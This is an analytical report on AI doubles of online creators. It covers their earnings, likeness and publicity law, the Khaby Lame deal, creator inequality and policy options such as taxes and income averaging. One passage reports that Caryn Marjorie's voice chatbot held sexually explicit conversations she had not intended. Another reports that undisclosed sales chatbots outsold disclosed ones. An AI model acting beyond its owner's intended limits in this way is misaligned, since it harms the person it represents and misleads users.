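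One early double earned far more per follower than the example assumes, but only briefly. In May 2023 Caryn Marjorie, who had about 1.8 million Snapchat followers, began selling conversations with a voice chatbot of herself at $1 a minute. A one-week test brought in $71,610, according to an income statement from her business manager. That is nearly 1,200 hours of conversation, about seven times the number of hours in a week. At that rate, she would have earned about 16 cents per follower in four weeks. But the chatbot began holding sexually explicit conversations that Marjorie had not intended, and she later closed it.

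In 2023 Meta put the faces of celebrities such as Kendall Jenner and Snoop Dogg on chatbots with invented names and personalities. It withdrew them in 2024, less than a year later. The chatbots didn't have the celebrities' opinions or histories, so this failure is only weak evidence about doubles that imitate the whole person.

Some people who work with creators doubt there is much demand for doubles yet. Justin Miclat, who runs a talent agency for live streamers, told TheWrap that he did not expect doubles to replace streamers or greatly improve on them in the short term, although AI had saved work behind the scenes. His firm depends on live streamers, so he benefits if doubles don't replace them.

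AI doubles seem to have gone furthest in Chinese live shopping, where a host shows goods on video and viewers buy them during the broadcast. Digital avatars, which can sell around the clock, are booming there, according to Inc. Arabia. In June 2025 Luo Yonghao, one of China's best-known live sellers, and his co-host used AI doubles to present a show of more than six hours on a Baidu platform. Baidu reported that the show sold goods worth 55 million yuan (about $7.7 million), of which a host keeps only part. Baidu also supplied the technology, so it had a reason to publicise a good result. The show suggests that a star's double can sell, but it doesn't indicate what a beginner's double would earn.

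Less famous hosts may already have lost work. In September 2023 MIT Technology Review reported that Chinese companies were selling a basic AI copy of a host for about $1,100, and that hosts' average pay had fallen by 20% in a year. Weak consumer spending or a growing supply of hosts could also explain the fall. But AI doubles remove one advantage of lesser-known hosts, who could draw the late-night audience while the stars slept.

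If an AI double costs $1,100, the star in the chat example would recover that cost in less than two days, while the small creator would need five and a half months.

Sales may depend heavily on whether customers know they are talking to a machine. In a field experiment for *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbots identified themselves at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. The same fall in the chat example would leave the star's double with $4,000 and reduce the ratio to about six. Fans might react less strongly than these customers because they already like the person the double imitates, or more strongly because they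 came for the real person.

In advertising, the clothing company H&M announced in March 2025 that it would make doubles of 30 models with their consent. The models kept the rights to their doubles and could license them to other brands. This is better for models than handing over their likeness, but less popular models can still lose the work they used to get when a brand's first choice was busy, because a double is always available.

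### The Khaby Lame deal

Lame's $975 million agreement with Rich Sparkle is the best-known sale of a likeness, but it is a poor guide to what a double is worth. The all-share deal also covered his live and short-video commerce, his TikTok Shop, endorsements and advertising, according to Fortune (2026). The price therefore cannot be for the double alone, although Loyola University Chicago's *Digital Twins and the Right of Publicity* presents the deal as the purchase of a digital twin rather than a list of brand deals.

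Rich Sparkle promised the sellers 75 million shares, which works out at $13 each. TheWrap's January figures for the share price and market value imply that the company had only about 12 million shares at the time, so the sellers would have ended up with more than 80% of it. Lame was to become a controlling shareholder, according to Rich Sparkle Holdings' press release *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company* (2026). In effect, the sellers would have exchanged Lame's business for most of a small company whose main asset was that same business, so the shares would have been worth roughly what investors expected him to earn.

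The sale does not seem to have closed. Rich Sparkle announced on January 11 that it had completed the purchase, but TheWrap reports that completion still depended on due diligence and the stock exchange's approval in the company's March 31 filing. According to Inc. Arabia, the agreement made the deal void if the parties had not met or waived the conditions by February 28.

By October 23 the share price had fallen to $1.67, from $150 in the days after the announcement. Equibles' *ANPA · Rich Sparkle Holdings Ltd*, a stock-data page, listed 15.1 million shares on that date, too few to include the 75 million. At the October price, those 75 million shares would have been worth $125 million, while the whole company was worth about $25 million.

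Alicia Weaver of the media agency Mediassociates told TheWrap that the mechanics matched a pump-and-dump, a fraud in which people talk up a cheap share and sell it once the price rises. She doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part. Rich Sparkle did not respond to TheWrap's request for comment.

The company's sales forecast was also hard to believe. It expected Lame's followers to generate more than $4 billion in sales a year. That is about $11 a year from each of his 360 million followers across all platforms, a total that counts people twice if they follow him on two platforms. If 1% of them bought anything, each would have to spend more than $1,100 a year. Rich Sparkle's revenue over the latest 12 months was about $6.6 million.

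Lame has continued to sell his own endorsement in the usual way. In July 2026, Holafly, which sells mobile data plans for travellers, announced that he would be its global brand ambassador (Holafly, 2026).

A star might not keep all the money a double earns. Under the agreement, Anhui Xiaoheiyang, a Chinese live-commerce company, was to run Lame's commercial business worldwide, including the development of the double. If such an operator took 70% of what each double earned in the chat example, the star would make $24,000 instead of $38,000, and the ratio would be 6.6 instead of ten. Inequality among creators would rise less because much of the gain would go to the operator.

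Edward Klaris, an intellectual property lawyer, told TheWrap that creators, especially those with Lame's bargaining power, should ask for guaranteed minimum royalties and some guaranteed payments. A creator with 10,000 followers will probably have to accept whatever terms the operator offers everyone.

### Who should control a likeness

A creator can charge for her AI double only if the law stops others from making one without her permission. In the United States, the right of publicity provides this protection by letting people control the commercial use of their name, face, voice and other recognisable features. Judge Jerome Frank named it in 1953, in a case about baseball players' photographs on chewing-gum cards. Unlike a right to privacy, it lets people sell permission to use their likeness.

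Madow opposed the right of publicity. If the public does much to make someone famous, as it did with Einstein, it is unclear why the celebrity should collect all the income from that fame. He also argued that the right moves money from the many people who buy and use celebrity images to a few who are already rich. Adler's point that a rival can't quickly become a symbol herself strengthens his case, because the right also stops the rival from selling the star's face. In the chat example, if anyone could copy the star, the price of a copy would fall towards its running cost and she would lose most of her $20,000.

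The usual reply is that without the right, anyone could copy a small creator too. How much this matters depends on the cost of copying. A copyist can earn up to $20,000 from the star but at most $200 from the small creator, so if an unauthorised double costs $300 a month to run, only the star attracts copies. Once the cost falls to $10, it is also profitable to copy the small creator and thousands of others like her.

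She could also lose much more than $200. A copy that passes for her could take the live customers who pay her $3,600 a month, or recommend a fraudulent product to people who trust her. An impersonated star can warn millions of followers, and reporters will probably cover the story.

Madow's argument covers open imitations that nobody mistakes for the star, while much of the harm to small creators comes from deception. A law against passing off a copy as the real person would prevent most of that harm without giving stars control over every imitation. Small creators could still be harmed, because some fans might be content with a free copy even when they know it is a copy.

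The right is also worth more to people who can afford to enforce it. If a lawsuit costs $50,000, a star who loses $20,000 a month to copies would recover the cost in under three months. A creator who loses $200 a month would need more than 20 years, so she would benefit more from platforms removing copies quickly and for free than from a right to sue.

### Likeness laws in the United States, Denmark and the European Union

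American law on likeness comes mostly from the states and has often favoured famous people. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a Ford advertisement in which a former backing singer imitated her. The ruling covered distinctive, widely known voices, and few creators with 10,000 followers have such a voice.

Newer state laws offer more to ordinary people. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's voice, including simulations of it. A California law in force since January 2025 cancels certain contract terms that let a company use a digital replica for work the person would otherwise have done. It applies when the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the person had no lawyer or union negotiating for her. Small creators are the most likely to sign such contracts.

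The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover AI doubles in ordinary product advertisements. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would cover them. That version would give everyone a national right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and require platforms to take down unauthorised replicas after a complaint. It would also bar living adults from licensing their replicas for more than ten years at a time, which would keep beginners from signing away their likenesses for life before they knew what they were worth.

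In 2025, the Danish government proposed amending the Copyright Act to let anyone object to the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after their death, and parody and satire would remain legal. The draft did not require fame or commercial harm, so on paper it treated a creator with 300 followers the same as a film star. The government planned for the rules to take effect on March 31, 2026, though any version that parliament adopts may differ from the draft.

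The EU has no common right of publicity, and each member state has its own rules on the use of a person's image. But EU data protection law treats a recognisable face or voice as personal data, and a company that relies on a person's consent to use either must stop if the person withdraws it. Withdrawing consent may not free someone from an exclusive licence like Lame's, because a company can sometimes rely on a contract instead.

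The EU's AI Act also requires anyone who uses AI to make a realistic imitation of a real person to disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for obviously artistic or satirical work. The Act's original timetable set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty, which covers licensed doubles as well as fakes. If fans respond to disclosure as the customers in the sales-call experiment did, the rule would reduce the income of a star's double far more than that of a small creator's, because the star's double earns far more to begin with.

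## What concentrated creator income could mean for social stability

If AI replicas and loyal fans widen the income gap between a few stars and other creators, most people outside the business may never notice. Whether that gap could unsettle a society depends partly on how many people make a living as creators and how much they earn.

### How many people earn a living as creators

The most quoted figure for the United States is 1.5 million full-time creators in 2024, up from 200,000 in 2020. It comes from *Measuring the Digital Economy* (Deighton and Kornfeld, 2025), which the Interactive Advertising Bureau commissioned and Amazon, Google and Meta helped to fund. The Bureau commissions these studies to educate legislators, according to Axios' *Digital creator jobs jump 7.5x since pandemic* (2025). If the figure were right, creators would make up about 0.9% of employed Americans.

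Deighton and Kornfeld estimated the number of American creators from total income instead of counting people. They started from a Goldman Sachs estimate that 2 million creators worldwide earn over $100,000 a year, and assumed that half of the market is American. They divided the resulting $100 billion by the average US wage of $66,622, so a star who earns $6.7 million counts as 100 creators. Goldman Sachs published no method for its estimate. The growth since 2020 is also uncertain, because Deighton and Kornfeld concede that their earlier figure may have been too low.

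Bank records suggest a smaller creator workforce. In 2024, 0.20% of Bank of America's customers had creator income. If that share is typical of American adults, a little over 500,000 people have any such income, about half the number said to earn more than $100,000 from creating. The bank may miss people paid only by brands, but that group would have to be very large to close the gap. US creators are expected to earn $20.6 billion from social media in 2026, enough to pay about 310,000 people the average wage.

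Most creators have another source of income. In CreatorIQ's *The State of Creators*, 67% of those surveyed earned less than $10,000 a year from creating, and 62% said it was not their main income. Creators also provide work for others, such as editors and studio owners. YouTube estimates that its platform supported more than 540,000 full-time-equivalent US jobs in 2025, including these indirect jobs.

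### Creators' weight in national inequality

Few of the highest-paid Americans are entertainers. *Jobs and Income Growth of Top Earners* (Bakija, Cole and Heim, 2012) used tax returns to identify the occupations of almost everyone in the top 0.1%. Executives, managers, supervisors and financial professionals made up about 60% of the group and accounted for 70% of the rise in its share of national income between 1979 and 2005. According to Truthout's *Who Are the 1 Percent*, people whom the tax data list as "not working or deceased" outnumber those in arts, media and sports by more than two to one.

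These figures stop in 2005, the year YouTube opened, so they miss today's creators. Creators' incomes are still small relative to the economy. If the top 1% of creators took 60% of the $100 billion, the share they had of Twitch payouts, their $60 billion would be about 0.2% of US output. Using the $20.6 billion forecast and the 21% share of brand payments that the top 1% had in 2025, it would be less than 0.02%. The top 0.1% of all American earners received 8% of pre-tax income in 2006, and AI could double every star creator's earnings without changing that share much.

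Successful creators do resemble a much larger group, the working-age owners of mid-sized private firms. Smith, an economist at the US Treasury, and colleagues linked 11 million firms to their owners and found that this group receives most of the top profits from privately held businesses. When an owner retires or dies early, profit falls by three quarters. By the test of imagining a stranger in charge, the income of many of these owners also depends heavily on them personally.

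### Inequality and unrest in general

Economists and political scientists disagree about whether unequal countries are less stable. *Income Distribution, Political Instability, and Investment* (Alesina and Perotti, 1996) compared 71 countries between 1960 and 1985 and found more political instability in the more unequal ones. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) found that income inequality did not help predict where civil wars broke out after 1945. Inequality may also make people give up on politics. *Economic Inequality and Democratic Political Engagement* (Solt, 2008) found that everyone except the richest discussed politics and voted less in more unequal democracies.

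All of these studies measure inequality across whole countries. No research has linked inequality among creators to unrest, and creators earn too little in total to change a country's inequality figures by themselves. Any effect would have to come through creators' influence on the careers people attempt, the wealth they see and the voices they listen to.

### Too many people chasing a few prizes

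Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that high pay at the top draws too many people into arts and sports. According to Adler's summary of the book, the extra people give up income from ordinary jobs, and some neglect the education they would need to get a good job, so false dreams of success can cause poverty. Frank and Cook wanted the government to limit what stars earn so that fewer people would try to become stars.

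Rosen reviewed the book in 1996 and doubted that the problem was large. He thought people who seek stardom soon learn their odds and leave quickly if the odds are bad. He also thought the poor are generally not poor because they dream of being rich.

An example shows what changes when contenders quit quickly. Suppose the winner of a contest earns $1 million a year for ten years, everyone who enters has the same chance, and an ordinary job pays $40,000. People keep entering until the prize, divided by the number of contenders, just covers the wages they expect to lose.

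| Time before losers give up | Contenders | Wages lost by each loser |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 25 | $400,000 |
| One year | 241 | $40,000 |
| One month | 2,881 | $3,333 |

The contenders together give up $10 million in wages in every row, as much as the winner earns. Rosen's quick exit spreads that loss over more people, so nobody is ruined, but it does not reduce the total. AI tools that let a beginner find out in a month what used to take a year would have the same effect, with many more people trying and failing but each losing much less.

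Entrants give up more in total if they overrate their chances. If everyone thinks their chance of winning is twice what it is, 482 people enter in the one-year case, and together they give up nearly twice what the winner earns. Halving the prize, as Frank and Cook might propose, would reduce the number of entrants to about 232.

The example exaggerates the cost because every contender in it leaves her job. Someone who makes videos in the evening loses little income, and she may enjoy the work.

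Content creation has overtaken medicine and space travel as the career Generation Z most wants, according to Fortune's *The creator economy is headed for $500 billion* (2026). In a 2023 survey by the polling firm Morning Consult, 57% of Americans in that generation said they would become influencers if they had the chance. But saying yes in a survey takes no commitment, and so few people have any creator income that most of those who like the idea can't have earned anything from it.

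Many of those who do earn something soon stop. The share of Bank of America's customers with creator income more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, then fell for three years. Fortune reported in November 2024 that average monthly income from creating, excluding brand deals, had exceeded a full-time worker's average weekly pay only once in five years. EMARKETER says that burnout, unpredictable income and growing competition are pushing many creators towards traditional jobs. All this fits Rosen's reply. But the bank's figures show only the net change, not how long each person tried or what she gave up.

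Rosen's argument is weaker when people commit before they learn their odds. Arizona State University is about to offer a major in content creation. A student who finds out after a four-year degree that she has no audience will have a harder time going back to her old plans than one who finds out after a month of posting.

### The lost pleasure of practising an art

Adler describes a further loss that does not appear in anyone's earnings. Artists enjoy practising their art, and economists call this enjoyment psychic income. When a star takes an artist's audience, the star gains the money, but no one gains the enjoyment the artist loses.

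Whether it is a waste for a star to displace other artists depends on why she won. If she is more talented, as in Rosen's theory, the displaced artists' work was worse, and there is little reason to keep them employed. If she is merely more popular, the enjoyment they lose by giving up their art should count against the benefit audiences get from following the same person. Adler does not extend the argument to every trade. Mechanisation also displaced many carpenters who would have liked to stay, but cheap furniture was almost certainly worth more to buyers than carpentry was to the carpenters.

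Online creators lose less in this way than stage performers do, because anyone can still post. Adler thinks the pleasure of practising an art may require a minimum audience but does not grow as the audience does. A hobbyist may feel no worse if people watch her videos for three hours a week instead of five, but she loses what she valued if nobody watches them. A flood of AI uploads could leave a great many hobbyists without viewers and not affect any measure of income.

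### Resentment of visible wealth

Unlike most executives, creators show their wealth to millions of people. Making other people's income easier to see can increase relative deprivation, which is the belief that one is unfairly worse off than others and the anger that follows. Perez-Truglia (2020) found in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29% after Norway's tax records became easy to search online in 2001.

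Unhappiness does not necessarily lead to protest, and the best evidence that social media encourages protest suggests it does so by making protests easier to organise. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied Russian cities in 2011. To separate the effect of VK, Russia's main social network, from other differences between cities, it used the home towns of people who had studied with VK's founder. A 10% increase in VK's reach raised the number of protesters by 19%. VK did not turn its users against the government, so easier organising seems the likelier explanation.

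People also care about how the rich got their money. *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020) reports an experiment in which Americans and Norwegians could redistribute pay between two workers. They accepted much more inequality when the better-paid worker had produced more than when she had been lucky. If audiences agree with Rosen that stars earn more because of their talent, they will mostly accept a star's income. They have more reason to resent it if they come to agree with Adler that she was lucky, though his theory implies that her fans are the least likely to believe this.

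Nepal's uprising of September 2025 is the case that comes closest to linking online displays of wealth with unrest. In the weeks before it, young Nepalis shared posts about "nepo kids", the children of politicians, contrasting their designer goods and foreign holidays with ordinary people's poverty. On September 4 the government ordered internet providers to block 26 unregistered platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. On September 8 police fired on protesters and killed 19 people. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, and more than 70 people died in all.

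The posts illustrated the protesters' complaint about corruption, which was that officials' families were living on public money. Some of the officials' children had large followings, but the protests were not about income from sponsorship or subscriptions. The ban and the killings also angered people who had never seen the posts. Nepal is therefore evidence that visible political or inherited wealth can feed unrest, but it is hardly any evidence about wealth that comes from money fans chose to give.

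Online, wealth earned from followers can look the same as wealth gained through political connections. A viewer who sees a young woman with an expensive handbag may not know whether the money came from her followers or her father's ministry. Creators could attract some resentment as a result, and some of it may be fair when the creator has rich parents.

China's government treats displays of wealth as dangerous, whatever their source. Its internet regulator has run several campaigns against them, and in May 2024 platforms blocked Wang Hongquanxing, an influencer with more than four million followers who had boasted that he never went out in clothes and jewellery worth less than 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). There is no public evaluation of whether these campaigns reduced resentment. They also remove displays of wealth without reducing inequality, which may be a large part of their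 appeal to the government.

Seeing others succeed can also make people hopeful. In 1973, the economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel. When the next lane starts to move, drivers in the stuck lane are pleased at first because they expect to move soon. If their lane stays stuck, they become furious. Young people who want to be influencers may still be at the hopeful stage. If the middle tier of creators shrinks, more of them will find out that they aren't advancing.

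### Political reach

A host with a large, trusting audience can influence an election. Garthwaite and Moore (2013), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, estimated that the television host Oprah Winfrey's endorsement won Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They compared areas where her magazine and the books she recommended sold well with areas where they did not. Some creators have run for office themselves. In June 2024 Fidias Panayiotou, a Cypriot YouTuber who ran without a party, won about 19% of the national vote and a seat in the European Parliament.

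Concentration matters because the opinions of many separate hosts tend to cancel out. Suppose each host can persuade 1% of her listeners to change their vote. One host with 10 million listeners moves 100,000 votes in one direction. A thousand hosts with 10,000 listeners each also move 100,000 votes in total, but if they choose sides at random, the net shift is typically about 3,200. Listeners often agree with their host already, so one big host would move fewer votes. Real hosts don't choose sides at random, so many small ones could have a larger net effect.

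It is also easier to buy the support of a few hosts than of a thousand. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid well-known political commentators to make videos. Commentators said they had not known where the money came from. A rich star can afford to refuse such an offer, while a struggling creator may not ask many questions. A wider income gap could therefore make stars more independent and other creators cheaper to buy.

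The influence of the biggest creators is the most plausible of the dangers, because influence depends on audience size, and the biggest audiences are very big even though creators' income is small. That influence comes mainly from concentrated attention, so taxing a host's income would not reduce it.

### Dependence on selling oneself

If AI takes over other work, more people may try to make a living from the one thing it cannot supply, their own identity. The evidence that AI is already taking jobs from young people is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount.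 A 2026 Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

Laid-off tech and finance workers began turning to creator work in 2023, according to Fortune. So far, though, more people have quit than started, and the share of people with creator income fell in those years.

The market could not support many more creators. If AI displaced 1% of American workers, that would be about 1.6 million people. Even if they took all $20.6 billion in social media revenue from existing creators, they would receive less than $13,000 each. Advertisers' spending may keep growing, but viewers' time will not grow fast enough for creator work to replace a large number of lost jobs. The more likely risk is that displaced workers spend their savings trying and failing to earn a living as creators.

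### Strain on creators

Even successful creators can find their following hard to live with. Julianna Pillemer of New York University and her colleagues interviewed 54 visual artists and musicians with very large online followings, as she describes in Fortune. Many felt trapped by their fans. An illustrator with millions of followers said he would "rather die than make relatable comics", which is what his audience came for. Others constantly checked how their posts were doing, and one said a single mean comment could ruin her week.

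In what the researchers call audience entanglement, the audience begins to shape what the creator makes, then the meaning she finds in her work and how she sees herself. Pillemer found it in people of every age, gender and nationality she spoke to. A baker who is tired of bread can sell cakes, but a creator who is tired of the identity she sells has to change who she appears to be in front of the people who pay her.

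The study covered 54 successful artists and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common the problem is among creators or whether smaller creators suffer more. It also doesn't directly address unrest, and people who feel like this are more likely to quit than to protest. It does suggest that a larger share of income would not make top creators much happier, and that some of the young people who envy them are mistaken about the job.

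### Taxes on high earnings

Changes to recommendation systems affect who gets attention. Governments can instead act on the resulting income, most directly by taxing it.

Economic theory gives some support to high taxes on stars. If a performer earns $1 million and could earn $40,000 in another job, she would still rather perform when the state takes 90%. Lower rewards would also reduce the number of people trying to become stars, as Frank and Cook wanted. The usual objection is that high earners respond by working less, hiding income or leaving.

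The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of taxable income, which measures how much reported income grows when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. Bakija and colleagues cite simulations of the US tax system of the time. With an elasticity of 0.2, raising one more dollar from top earners wastes 31 cents, and revenue peaks at a tax rate of 78%. With an elasticity of 0.8, it wastes $6.57, and revenue peaks at 41%. One influential estimate is 0.4. Creators' elasticity could be above average because they can keep their audience when they move to another country. *Taxation and International Migration of Superstars* (Kleven, Landais and Saez, 2013) found that top foreign footballers in Europe were strongly drawn to countries that taxed them less, even though they had to join a new club to move.

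A special tax on creators would be a poor version of this idea. Ma reports that a Republican candidate for governor of Florida has proposed a 50% "sin tax" on people who sell subscriptions on OnlyFans, a site best known for adult content. If it applied from the first dollar, it would take $2,500 from someone who earned $5,000. It would also miss podcasters who earn as much as an OnlyFans star. A higher tax on all very large incomes would treat equal earners equally, and it would reach the executives and financiers who make up most top earners.

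Small creators are hard to tax. Donovan, the UBS economist, points out that collecting tax from every tiny business can cost more than it brings in, which is why many countries exempt some of this income. He thinks governments may have to reconsider the exemptions, which would raise money from the lowest-earning creators. Stars are much cheaper to pursue. In December 2021, Chinese tax authorities imposed 1.34 billion yuan (about $210 million) in taxes and fines on a single livestream seller, Viya.

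Adler's more unusual proposal would tax people for following the crowd. Each purchase is taxed, and the government gives each artist a limited number of rebate certificates to hand out to buyers for free. With a million buyers and a target of 1,000 artists, each artist gets 1,000 certificates. Once a star has used hers up, her next buyer has to pay the tax or choose the most popular artist who still has some. Buyers decide which artists succeed, and nobody ends up paying the tax if it is high enough.

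The scheme would spread income widely among creators who sell subscriptions, but most videos are free, so there is no purchase to tax. Anyone who claims to be an artist could get certificates, including, today, someone who runs a hundred AI personas. The scheme would also stop most fans from following the person they like best, which would be a large loss for them.

### Support and insurance for irregular earners

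Income support helps people regardless of why their income fell. In 2022, Ireland began testing it on artists and other arts workers, paying 2,000 of them €325 a week and comparing them with applicants who were not chosen in a random draw. The recipients spent more time on their art and reported less anxiety. The test did not cover people who live from sponsorship, and it was too small to show what would happen to a market if everyone in it received the payments.

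The design of income support affects how many people try to become stars. If everybody receives a payment, a contender still gives up $40,000 by leaving her job, but the loss is easier to bear, which may persuade cautious people to try. Paying only creators $15,000 a year would cut the loss to $25,000 and, in the one-year case above, raise the number of contenders from 241 to about 386. This would add to the crowding that Frank and Cook worried about.

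Insurance deals with a narrower problem, the month or year when a creator's videos stop reaching people. France has long run a special unemployment scheme for performers and stage technicians, who qualify by working 507 hours in a year. Creators would fit this scheme badly. Ma reports that Donovan thinks their hours may be even harder to measure than their sales. An insurer also can't easily tell whether a creator has had bad luck or stopped trying.

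Income averaging avoids that difficulty because it needs only tax returns. Suppose the tax is 20% on the first $50,000 and 40% above that. A creator who earns $200,000 from a hit in one year and nothing in the next four pays $70,000. Someone who earns $40,000 in each of the five years pays $40,000 in total. Averaging would give the first creator back $30,000. It costs the government little and suits creators whose income can collapse overnight when feeds stop showing their work, but it doesn't help the majority who never have a hit.

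### Payment for training data

AI companies trained their models partly on creators' work, often without asking or paying for it. Paying creators would compensate them for that use, whereas likeness laws protect only their face, voice and other personal features. Chaimanowong describes two ways to pay them. An AI company can pay for the data in advance. The picture agency Shutterstock, for example, licenses its collection and shares the revenue among contributors according to how much they supplied. Or the company can share the finished model's earnings in proportion to each person's influence on the output.

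If creators were paid by volume, someone who posts 20 AI videos a day would get 140 times as much as someone who makes one good video a week, unless the company could tell the two apart. Paying by influence on the model would be fairer, but Chaimanowong notes that the leading way to measure influence often requires retraining the model on different subsets of the data. This is practical only for a few large suppliers, and researchers dispute whether methods that need less computation measure influence properly in large models.

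The sums would also be small for most people. One survey implies that 38.7 million Americans have more than 1,000 followers, though Deighton and Kornfeld doubt that its sample was representative. A fund of $1 billion a year, split equally, would give each of them about $26. If the money were divided by attention instead, and the top 1% had 40% of the attention, they would receive roughly $1,000 each and everyone else about $16. The money would compensate people for the use of their work, but a middle-tier creator who had lost her sponsors could not live on it.
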